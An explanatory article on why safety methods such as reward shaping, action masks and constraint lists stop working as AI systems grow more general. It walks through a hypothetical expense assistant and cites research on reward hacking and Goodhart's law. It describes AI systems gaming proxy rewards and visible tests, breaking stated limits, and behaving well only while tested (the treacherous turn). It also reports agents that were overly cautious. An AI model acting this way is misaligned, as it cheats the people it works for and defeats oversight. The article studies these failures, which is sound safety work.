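# Safety methods that work for narrow AI systems but break as generality grows

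## What makes a system narrow, and what changes as it becomes general?

A narrow AI system is built for a single task or a small family of tasks, such as playing Go or predicting the shape of a protein, and has a limited set of actions. Many AI safety methods were developed for such systems, which are small enough for engineers to test thoroughly. Designers adjust what the system is rewarded for, write down what it must not do, block particular actions in software, or train it on examples of good conduct. Developers have since built more general systems that do many kinds of work and act through browsers, email and payment software. Whether the older methods still keep these systems safe depends on why they worked for narrow ones.

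Generality means how wide a range of tasks, situations and actions a system can handle, though definitions differ in the details. The EU's AI Act, quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), refers to models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) leans towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, though it is not obvious where one task stops and the next begins. An influential scheme by Morris and colleagues had two levels of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue instead that generality comes in degrees, and they propose a scale from 0 to 5. They give the Go program AlphaGo a 1, a Waymo self-driving car a 2 and the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 a 3. A more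 general system does not always score higher on other properties. The Waymo car scores above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, impact on the world and the complexity of its goals.

### An assistant with three buttons

In an invented example, a company installs an assistant to settle its employees' expense claims. A claim appears on a screen, and the assistant presses one of three buttons: approve, reject, or refer to a human. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and feedback, the assistant is called the agent and the claims system is called its environment. The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose, here the claim on the screen with its amount, its receipt and the employee's record. Each button press is an action, and the action space, the set of actions the agent can choose from at a given moment, has three members.

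A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each state. After each action the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores how the agent is doing, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to maximise as an expected sum, which in slightly simplified notation is:

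V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at each step up to the last step T, R is the reward function, and E is the average over chance events, such as which claims arrive.

The company wants honest claims paid promptly and dishonest ones stopped. A score for exactly that would be the true reward, but nobody can measure it directly. So the designers train the assistant on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as one point for every claim closed and minus five for every decision that an auditor later reverses. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward. For example, the assistant might learn to approve every claim from the one department the auditors never visit.

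With three buttons, the designers could check every possible behaviour by brute force. Suppose the assistant sees only three yes-or-no facts about a claim: whether it has a receipt, whether it exceeds the limit, and whether the supplier is known. That makes eight states. If the assistant always presses the same button in the same state, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible policies, which a computer can run through in seconds. A fourth button would raise the number to 4⁸ = 65,536.

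Then the company gives the assistant email so that it can chase missing receipts. A fifty-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10²⁰⁰ forms, nearly all of them gibberish, which is too many for any computer to go through. Later the company gives the assistant a computer with a browser and access to the personnel files and the payment system.

### Four axes of generality

Adding email and the computer changed several things at once, as upgrades tend to. For safety, it helps to consider four changes separately: more actions, longer plans, more varied tasks and situations, and stronger search for good plans.

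A system with more actions available usually has more ways to reach the same result. With three buttons, money leaves the company only when the assistant presses approve. With a computer, the assistant could also raise the employee's limit, alter a record or pay from another budget. The number of actions also grows when existing ones are divided into finer steps. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a program to drive cars in a traffic simulator and rounded its accelerations to coarser or finer steps, keeping the model size fixed. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed roughly level while the true reward fell.

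A longer plan can also be bad as a whole even when every step in it looks acceptable. An assistant with email might suggest that an employee resubmit a €900 dinner as three claims of €300, each under the limit. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from programming that length matters. It gave coding agents 30 jobs, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked features separately, but not a second set, which checked the same features in combination. The gap between the two pass rates grew with the size of the job. Its 90th percentile, which tracks the bad cases, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The fit is loose, and the gap includes ordinary bugs as well as attempts to game the visible tests.

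An agent's ordinary competence can also fail on tasks longer than those it trained on. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small language model trained on four-action workflows failed on longer ones, although models of the same size did well on sixteen-action workflows when trained on that length. Safe behavior learned on short tasks may fail on longer ones too.

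The third axis is variety. An assistant that has handled only taxis and hotel rooms now gets a claim for a wheelchair ramp, or a request to draft the expenses policy itself. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a teacher that followed safety requirements or one that ignored them. One agent was a small language model doing customer-records work in a simulated browser. They measured error as distance from the teacher, not as harm done. On the tasks it had trained on, the agent copied the two teachers about equally well, with an error of 16.5 for the safe one and 15.8 for the unsafe one. On new tasks, the error for the unsafe teacher rose only to 16.9, while the error for the safe teacher rose to 25.9. Slutzky and colleagues suggest, and partly prove for a simple class of control problems, that this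 happens because safe execution depends on the task in a more complicated way than execution alone does.

Safety does sometimes carry over to new tasks. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on resource-management tasks, with a penalty whenever it broke a stated requirement. The model was then tested on 32 unseen tasks in which the rules about evidence changed midway. It finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the same model trained without the penalty. Shen's model learned from the consequences of its own actions, whereas the agents of Slutzky and colleagues copied a teacher. That may explain some of the difference between their results, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same tasks.

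Stronger search helps an agent find a good plan among those already open to it, through a larger model, longer training, or more time to try alternatives. With the same three buttons and the same kinds of claim, a better searcher might discover that auditors only sample claims closed before noon. Its policy set, meaning all the policies it can find and carry out, has widened even though its action space has not. Pan and colleagues use "optimization power" for the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and they count action space and quality of observation towards it along with model size and training. Grouping these factors is reasonable for their purpose, but it obscures differences that matter here.

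In the programming experiments, two kinds of stronger search had different effects on the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. More capable models had smaller gaps than weaker ones, but letting an agent search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups made the worst cases worse. The gap widened on larger jobs.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they measured how much of a model's error comes from going wrong in different ways on different attempts. Among the 2025 models they tested, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took longer sequences of actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

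Harder tasks aren't always longer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that models cheated more often as puzzles got harder, across most models and games, although the same exploits were available at every difficulty. A harder Tower of Hanoi has more disks and takes more moves, but a harder Wordle ends sooner because it allows fewer guesses.

Such mismatches are likely because safety methods rest on assumptions, and each axis weakens a different one. Checking every action depends on being able to list the actions, and longer plans don't change that list. A habit learned from past cases depends on new cases resembling them, and adding a fourth button doesn't necessarily change the cases. If the company doubles the size of its model, keeps the three buttons and finds no new misconduct, it has learned something about the effects of better search but very little about what the model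 would do with email. The axes can also combine, as when email creates a loophole that goes unused for a year until a better model finds it.

### Four methods that suit three buttons

Reward shaping adds extra reward during training to guide an agent towards its goal. Auditors take weeks to reverse bad decisions, so the designers give the assistant a small immediate bonus for referring any claim that lacks a receipt. This works because each claim leaves the queue after one press, so it can earn the bonus only once. Murphy's soccer-playing agent gets a reward every time it touches the ball, so it might learn to keep touching the ball instead of trying to win.

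A constraint list sets out, in writing or code, what the agent must not do and what it must keep below a limit. The company's list forbids the assistant from approving a claim over €500 without a receipt, or more than €3,000 in claims per employee in a month. Since the assistant can spend money only by approving claims, rules about approval cover every way it could make a forbidden payment.

An action mask sets the probability of specified actions to zero before the agent acts. Suppose an agent would approve a claim with probability 0.7, refer it with probability 0.2 and reject it with probability 0.1. If the receipt is missing, the mask removes approval and rescales the other two probabilities to two-thirds and one-third. This works because the software can check the record for a receipt and each action has one known effect.

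A demonstration-based norm is a rule that a system infers from examples of good behaviour. The designers train the assistant on ten years of decisions by the company's most careful clerks, and it learns that a late taxi home is an acceptable expense but a minibar bill is not, though nobody wrote either rule down. New claims look much like old ones, and the clerks had the same three choices as the assistant.

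### Three meanings of "break"

People who disagree about whether a safety method still works are sometimes talking about different kinds of failure.

A safety method can stay in place and still fail to prevent unsafe behaviour. For example, the mask still greys out the approve button, but the assistant emails a manager, who approves the claim by hand. In one of Shen's experiments, the instructions limited the use of an outside service, and exceeding the limit could earn more reward than any permitted strategy. Before training, the model committed violations that earned this extra reward in 12.5% of attempts. After training on task reward alone, it did so in 70.8%, with the limit still in its instructions.

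In other cases, the designers can no longer build or compute the method. A complete mask for email would need either a decision on whether to allow each of those 10²⁰⁰ messages or a reliable rule for predicting what a message will lead its reader to do, and the company has neither. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on AI safety strategies, describes a similar idea, "implementation competitiveness", which concerns how hard a proposal is to carry out.

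The remaining possibility is that the method keeps the system safe only by making it nearly useless. An assistant that refers every claim to a human never overpays anyone, but humans still have to handle every claim. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice, where agents lose some performance without becoming useless. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety limits, includes a task called Walker Pathway in which direct training produced overly cautious agents that took less risk than they were allowed. One of the algorithms also earned less reward on every task as the limits tightened.

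The same weakness can let harm through or make the system less useful, depending on how the designers respond. If they cannot vet an assistant's outgoing email, they may block only the messages they know to be bad, and some harmful ones will get out. Or they may block all email, and then the assistant cannot ask for a receipt.

### Methods outside their intended setting

If the company moves its three-button mask to an assistant with a browser and payments are then misdirected, the mask is not faulty, because it still controls the one button its designers said it would. The mistake was relying on the mask in a setting where nobody had argued that it would be enough.

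AI developers already use model cards, documents that describe a system for its users, to specify the system's intended uses. Designers could do the same for a safety method by stating the actions, length of plan, range of tasks and strength of search for which they built it. Those limits would then determine whether to blame any harm on the method or on whoever used it beyond them. *Robustness to Scale*, a short essay on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), sets a more demanding standard. It argues that a proposal should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's capabilities change, and that its safety should not depend on the system's power staying limited. The essay accepts that designers may choose to do without this property, as long as they do so knowingly.

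Stronger search makes it harder to tell whether a safety method has failed or was used outside its intended scope. The supplier may replace the assistant's model with a better one while the buttons, the screen and the claims stay the same. The assistant is still doing the job its designers had in mind, so if it now games the old proxy reward, the method seems to have failed, unless the designers had specified how capable a model it could handle. With language-model agents, which act through tools over many steps, the intended use may be as broad as "help with office work". Designers who offer a safety method for that use can hardly say later that email was outside its scope.

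## Why would a wider choice of actions undo a working safety method?

A system that pursues a goal looks for the plan that best achieves it. If its designers got the goal slightly wrong, the highest-scoring plan on a short list may still be a good one, because no plan on the list exploits the mistake. A longer list may include a plan that scores higher on the same goal but does a lot of harm, even if no part of the system malfunctions.

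Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, calls this "more options, more problems". Arbital's *Context disaster* sets it out as three inequalities. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on alignment.)

The inequalities use two measures of an outcome. V is how good the outcome is by human values. V is zero if the AI is not run, so the AI does good if V is above zero and harm if V is below it. U is how good the outcome is by the AI's own goal, whatever that turns out to be after training. For an agent that has learned to maximise its proxy reward, U is the proxy reward and V is the true reward.

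Π₁ is the narrow policy set that the AI has at time t, and Π₂ is the wider one that it has at a later time u. The AI and its programmers may expect different things, so E_P stands for an average that uses the AI's probabilities and E_Q for one that uses the programmers'. At each time, the AI picks the policy with the highest expected U that it has found a way to carry out:

π₁ = the policy in Π₁ with the highest E_P,t[ U | π ]

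π₂ = the policy in Π₂ with the highest E_P,u[ U | π ]

The problem arises when all three of these hold:

E_Q,t[ V | π₁ ] > 0

E_P,t[ V | π₁ ] > 0

E_P,u[ V | π₂ ] < 0

At first, both the programmers and the AI expect the chosen policy to do good. When the AI later chooses from the wider set, it expects its choice to do harm by human values, even though U has not changed.

Because the last line uses the AI's own probabilities, teaching the AI more about human values would not help. It could understand that people would hate the result and still choose π₂, since it chooses by U, not V. If the second line were negative instead, the AI would know from the start that its plan would lead to a result people would not like. Arbital treats that case separately as a "treacherous turn", in which the AI deliberately behaves well during tests.

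Arbital's example comes from an early published proposal to teach an AI its goal by showing it pictures of smiling people. A weak AI can make people smile only by doing its job well. A more capable one could drug them or produce realistic models of smiling faces.

### The expense assistant with more options

U is the number of claims the expense-claims assistant closes per day. It leaves out the auditors' penalty to keep the arithmetic simple. V is the benefit to the company, with each properly settled claim worth 1. The figures are invented.

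| Policy | Available in | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each claim and settle it | Narrow and wide sets | 40 | 40 |
| Return unclear claims to the employee | Narrow and wide sets | 30 | 25 |
| Mark every claim a duplicate | Wide set only | 500 | −200 |
| Move all claims to an unused account | Wide set only | 490 | −190 |

With the narrow set of actions, the assistant checks and settles claims because 40 is more than 30. This is also the best policy for the company, so designers who test the assistant at this stage will correctly find nothing wrong with that version.

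Then the company gives the assistant access to the claims database. The assistant can now close 500 claims a day by marking every claim a duplicate, which leaves the employees unpaid. The assistant switches to this method, and V falls from 40 to −200.

The designers notice and ban the duplicate label. The highest remaining score is 490, for moving all the claims to an account nobody looks at, so V rises only to −190. If the designers ban that too, the assistant goes back to checking claims, and V returns to 40. It stays there until the assistant gets another tool or becomes clever enough to find another trick.

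Penalizing the duplicates policy works no better than banning it. Taking 11 points off lowers its score to 489, just enough to make the assistant switch to the unused account. A much larger penalty has the same effect. If the account trick did not exist, the designers would have to take off more than 460 points to make honest work the best option again.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern in general terms. People dislike an AI's best plan, X, so they add a penalty meant to cover it. The next-best plan is then often X′, the plan most like X that the penalty fails to cover, because X′ probably shares whatever made X score well. In the expense example, both tricks clear the queue without anyone reading a claim.

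The article tells a story about an AI that maximises human happiness. When its programmers penalise giving people heroin, it gives them cocaine instead. When they penalise every drug on the official schedule, it starts looking for a new one. Later it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign. After each patch the AI behaves well for a while, and the programmers can easily believe they have solved the problem.

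Arbital gives three preconditions for expecting this. One is that the AI must be searching for ways to reach a goal, so that it can find another route when one is blocked. A program that follows fixed steps will stop if somebody blocks one of them.

The domain must also be too rich for the designers to describe every relevant near-copy of the plan they want to forbid. Tic-tac-toe is too simple to meet this condition. Designers who want an agent to stay out of the centre square can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is a near-copy of the centre that their rule has missed. The designers of the three-button assistant can likewise go through its 6,561 policies and forbid every bad one in advance.

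The remaining condition is that nobody can say exactly what counts as a good result. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list all the good moves, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so a chess program doesn't need endless patches to identify which final positions are wins. The company has no such definition of an honest claim paid promptly. The pattern can still appear in chess if the program plays badly. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of an early program that keeps moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left-hand edge for the same reasons.

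People do something similar when they obey the letter of a law but not its spirit, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to mathematical models. People also tend to underestimate how much a short prohibition has to cover. The single word "poisonous", for example, refers to a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, estimate how fast the gaps multiply when an agent gets more tools. Each tool adds at least one thing that can go right or wrong, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fraction α of pairs interact, T tools give at least:

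N = T + α × T(T − 1)/2

Suppose that a fifth of all pairs of tools interact and the designers write one check per tool. With 10 tools, there are at least 19 things to check, and their checks cover at most 53% of them. With 100 tools, there are at least 1,090, and their checks cover at most 9%. Wang and Huang prove that the share covered falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

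The proof assumes that every item needs its own check, that each check takes some minimum effort, and that the fraction of tool pairs that interact doesn't shrink as the number of tools grows. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. For example, a single audit of where the money ended up might catch hundreds of bad combinations, whichever tools the assistant used.

Arbital concludes that designers should list the strategies an AI may use instead of allowing every strategy and then ruling out the bad ones. A three-button assistant already works this way, since its buttons are a complete list of what it may do.

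### When can a proxy never mislead?

The expense example shows that a wider policy set can spoil a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out for which policy sets a safe proxy exists at all. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a policy set, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

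J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two reward functions. The rewards are unhackable if no switch within the set raises one of these totals while lowering the other. Claims closed per day and benefit to the company are unhackable on the assistant's narrow set, where both measures rank checking above returning, but they are hackable on the wide set.

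Under this definition, adding policies can make an unhackable pair of reward functions hackable but never the reverse, because any two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders remain in the larger set.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe, because across the eight possible combinations of rooms, it never ranks one combination above another that the owner prefers. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two cleaned.

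Suppose the robot can now clean a room on some days and not on others. Cleaning only the attic, every second day, averages 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower for the owner, so the proxy that was safe for eight fixed policies is now hackable, even though the house and the rewards are the same.

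A stochastic policy may choose its actions at random, with set probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policy set contains all stochastic policies, a proxy reward can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is trivial, meaning that every policy scores the same on it, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically. For finite policy sets, by contrast, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

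The reason is geometric. A policy's visit counts record how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, usually with later steps counting for less. Its total reward is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for that action. We can therefore picture each policy as a point in space and each reward function as a direction, with better policies lying further along it. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step goes forward along one and backward along the other. A policy set that includes all stochastic policies has room to step in every direction, so it always contains a policy at the end of that step. A finite set has gaps between its points, so it may not contain such a policy.

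Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if we consider only policies within a fixed distance of the best score, however small, or only policies that are almost but not quite deterministic. It therefore applies even if a competent learner would never consider most possible policies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the result for finite sets by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. A set of two policies never meets this condition, because any two points lie on a line. With two policies, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them as the true reward does, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or ranks them in the opposite order, which makes it hackable.

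The theorem makes the contrast between narrow and general systems precise, because it shows that a proxy is safe only relative to a set of policies. Whether claims closed per day is a safe measure therefore depends on what the assistant can do.

Which of the two results applies depends on whether the assistant has finitely many policies, not simply on how many actions it has. An assistant with only three buttons to press has infinitely many policies if it may choose at random. An assistant that writes one of 10²⁰⁰ possible emails has finitely many if it never chooses at random and faces finitely many situations. By the theorem, a safe proxy exists for the email assistant, but that doesn't mean anyone can find it.

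Even a small finite set of policies leaves little room to simplify a reward. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of those policies correspond to any reward function. In each of the 12, a designer could simplify the reward by treating exactly one pair of policies as equal. Treating three policies as equal always made the reward trivial.

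### What the theorem leaves open

A hackable proxy may never cause any trouble, although only an unhackable one guarantees that no hacking will occur. The definition of hackability includes every reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to find it. It even includes harmless reversals, such as Skalse and colleagues' example of a dishwashing robot that could in principle score badly on its proxy while solving climate change. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents hack their rewards in practice.

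*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* limits the severity of a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any action, and suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. If the agent plans fewer than √(ε/δ) steps ahead, no policy can score more than ε above another in the model and more than ε below it in reality.

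When δ is 0.001 and the horizon is 10 steps, the guarantee limits reversals to about 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible total. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit rises to about 10, or 10% of the highest possible total. Actual reversals may be much smaller, but longer plans weaken the guarantee even when the model is no less accurate.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) look at how bad the results of a wrong reward could be when the reward depends only on outcomes and the agent knows its environment well. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary goal might make the world uninhabitable.

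Under these conditions, designers can avoid catastrophe only by giving an impractically large amount of information about what they want or by limiting the agent's capabilities. With the right limit, the same imperfect reward produces valuable results. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal is far worse than doing nothing in particular. That assumption is more plausible for a robot that can act freely in the world than for an assistant that can access only a claims database.

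### Goodhart's curse

The geometric argument shows that bad policies with high proxy scores can exist, and a statistical argument explains why a search would tend to find them. The statistical argument starts from Goodhart's law, usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, when regulators require banks to hold reserves of 3% by some exact definition, accountants find ways to meet the definition, and the figure becomes a worse guide to whether a bank is sound.

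Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* combines this with an effect from auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to everyone, and each bidder's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $2. No bidder is biased, but the winner is the one with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest upward error. That estimate is on average about $3 too high with ten bidders and about $6.50 too high with a thousand.

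The same thing happens when an agent estimates how good its options are and takes the one that looks best. In Arbital's example, some options are worth $10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Others are worth −$20, and its estimates of those have a standard deviation of $100. If the agent has one option of each kind, it will pick the bad one about 38% of the time. With five of each, it will pick a bad one about 90% of the time, even though it judges each option as accurately as before, because it is now very likely to overestimate at least one bad option by enough to make it look best.

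Goodhart's curse is this effect applied to an AI's goal. If U is an imperfect estimate of V, searching for very high values of U also means searching for places where U is too high. In the expense example, U equals V for checking claims but overstates it by 5 for returning them, 700 for marking duplicates and 680 for the unused account. The policy with the highest U also has the largest error.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that simply keeping the outputs that score well can be enough to make a system favor outputs that its evaluator overrates. An error that was rare before selection may become common after it, even if the system has no representation of the evaluator's weakness.

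Goodhart's curse doesn't always occur, and according to Arbital, nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for it. The researcher Scott Garrabrant described a harmless case, in which the proxy and the true value both follow bell curves and are positively correlated, as height and weight roughly are. Somebody who wants a heavy person but can measure only height should still choose the tallest. That person will probably be less extreme in weight than in height, but still heavy.

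Later work suggests that the effect of further optimisation depends heavily on how common extreme errors are. They are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve, but in a heavy-tailed distribution they are common enough to matter, though still unusual. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as the tail of the error grows heavier relative to the tail of the goal, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

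Earlier analyses mostly assumed that the error is independent of the goal, which is often unrealistic. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence does not change the kind of effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, and they constructed a case with a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation occurs.

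New actions can change how large a proxy's worst errors are. While the assistant could only press buttons, its proxy was never wrong by more than a few claims a day. Once the assistant had access to the database, the proxy could be wrong by 700. A designer who had measured the errors before then would have seen no sign of this.

### Would anyone build such a system?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in a comment under the article on unblocked strategies. He agreed with most of the reasoning but doubted that it described a system anyone would build. He thought a design of the form "maximise X, but rule out some bad solutions with penalty Y" was "totally doomed" for many reasons besides this one. He argued that people who want something they can't define explicitly should build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He expected reasonable researchers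 to work on such designs instead of patching hopeless ones, and he wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed at all.

Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano might disagree about whether advanced agents will choose actions for their consequences, or maximise anything over a rich set of options. Yudkowsky thought they would. He supposed that Christiano thought they would not, because Christiano had in mind "approval agents", which choose the actions that a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that once somebody spelled out the details of an approval agent, it would turn out to be maximising something. He also said he would edit the article to state that the problem depends on this kind of search.

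Christiano's point limits the argument's scope. An assistant that copies what careful clerks do isn't trying to maximise a score, so a wider choice of actions doesn't give it a new maximum to pursue. Marklund and colleagues likewise restrict their result to rewards for outcomes, which excludes training that evaluates actions directly, such as imitation. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, or else not optimising a reward at all.

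His prediction about what people would build has held up less well. Developers train language models to score highly on automatic tests and then give them written instructions about what not to do, which is close to the form he dismissed. Shen's model, trained on task reward alone, usually broke its written limit.

### Separating the causes

A wider choice of actions can lead to harm in three ways, and designers need to know which one they are dealing with.

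The wider choice of actions may have changed which policy scores highest on the proxy. The assistant would then mark every claim a duplicate because that earns the most points. The designers can check by scoring the harmful policy and the good one on the proxy. If the harmful policy scores higher, the reward itself needs to change.

A wider choice of actions may expose a gap in a safeguard. The mask still stops the assistant from approving claims without a receipt, but the assistant can now pay them from another budget. The gap already existed when the assistant had three buttons, but it did no harm because none of them gave access to the other budget. In this case, the designers should ask whether the safeguard would have stopped the payment if it had covered that budget too.

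The assistant may also face situations that differ from those in training. Once it can send email, for example, it must decide whether to forward an employee's medical receipt to a manager. The clerks whose decisions it learned from never faced that choice, so their records contain no example of it. If the assistant forwards the receipt, it has applied a habit to a case the habit doesn't fit, without gaining points or evading a rule. Designers would need to give it examples of such cases or have it ask a human.

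A safety method can fail for more than one reason at once. In the duplicates case, the highest-scoring action had changed, and the ban then failed to cover the unused account. To fix the ban, the designers would have to foresee that trick and whatever the assistant might try next. If the company had known how to measure properly settled claims, it could have scored only those, and neither trick would have raised the score.

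## Does reward shaping still steer a more capable agent?

Designers use reward shaping when a reward comes too late or too rarely for an agent to learn from it. This is a different problem from a reward that measures the wrong thing. But the agent may pursue the extra points for their own sake. For example, a soccer player rewarded for touching the ball might keep touching it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this risk. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus:

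F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes each step count for a little less than the last. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses about as much for moving back.

To see what this does to a whole plan, add up the bonuses along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

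The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every later potential, and after T steps only two terms are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term, provided the potentials stay within some limit. In a task that ends, designers can make this term zero by giving the final states a potential of zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

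### A loop that pays and a loop that doesn't

Suppose the expense assistant now has email. Each claim is incomplete, complete or settled. The assistant can obtain a missing receipt, which makes an incomplete claim complete. It can then settle the claim for a reward of 5, or return the receipt as illegible, which makes the claim incomplete again. The designers want it to chase receipts, so they add a reward of 1 whenever a claim becomes complete. The discount factor is 0.95.

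An assistant that gets the receipt and settles the claim earns 1 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75. An assistant that gets the receipt, returns it and asks for it again, forever, earns the progress bonus each time, for a higher total of 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …, or about 10.26.

Now the designers replace the bonus with a potential of 1 for a complete claim and 0 for the other two states. Getting the receipt earns 0.95. Returning it earns −1, which is discounted to −0.95 because it happens a step later, so the loop earns nothing. Settling the claim earns 0.95 + 0.95 × (5 − 1) = 4.75, the same as it would earn with no bonus.

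| What the assistant does | No bonus | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the receipt and settles the claim | 4.75 | 5.75 | 4.75 |
| Gets the receipt and returns it, forever | 0 | 10.26 | 0 |

The bonus worked for years because the assistant, with only three buttons, had no way to repeat a loop of actions. Adding email made such a loop possible, so the assistant could collect the bonus repeatedly without making progress on its task.

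Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, only potential-based bonuses preserve the best policy in every environment. Another kind of bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, as the plain bonus was with three buttons, but its safety depends on facts about that environment that an upgrade can change. They traced some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping schemes to bonuses that were not potential-based.

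### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the designers' original reward, so if that reward is wrong, shaping preserves the wrong policy. When the assistant could mark every claim a duplicate, doing so scored 500 and honest work scored 40. A potential-based bonus adds the same amount to both scores, so marking every claim a duplicate still scores 460 more.

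Designers cannot avoid this by giving bad states a low potential. Suppose they assign −100 to the state in which the claims carry false duplicate labels, and 0 to the state before it. The assistant loses 0.95 × 100 = 95 points when it enters the bad state, but gains (0.95 × −100) − (−100) = 5 points for every step it stays there. Discounted and summed over all later steps, those gains come to 95 points, which cancels the penalty.

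A potential-based bonus cannot act as a deterrent, because a deterrent has to change which policy is best. Designers who want to deter a behavior must use another kind of penalty and give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

Many learning agents keep a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent whose estimates start at the designer's potentials makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts without them and receives the shaping bonus. The bonus therefore works like a first guess. It can save a lot of time, but an agent with enough experience will correct it.

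The safe form of shaping steers a learner mostly while it is still learning. Real agents often stop short of the best policy, and a good first guess may well affect where they stop. But as an agent gets better at finding the best policy, its behavior depends more on the underlying reward and less on the shaping.

### Nine flawed rewards and larger networks

The main controlled experiment on what happens when stronger agents pursue a flawed reward is now four years old. Pan and colleagues used four simulators: a highway where an agent controlled some of the cars, an epidemic where it set social-distancing rules, the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river shooting enemies, and a patient with type 1 diabetes who needed insulin.

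Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, with three kinds of flaw. Some proxies included the right concerns but weighted them wrongly, others measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward, varying the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

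| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
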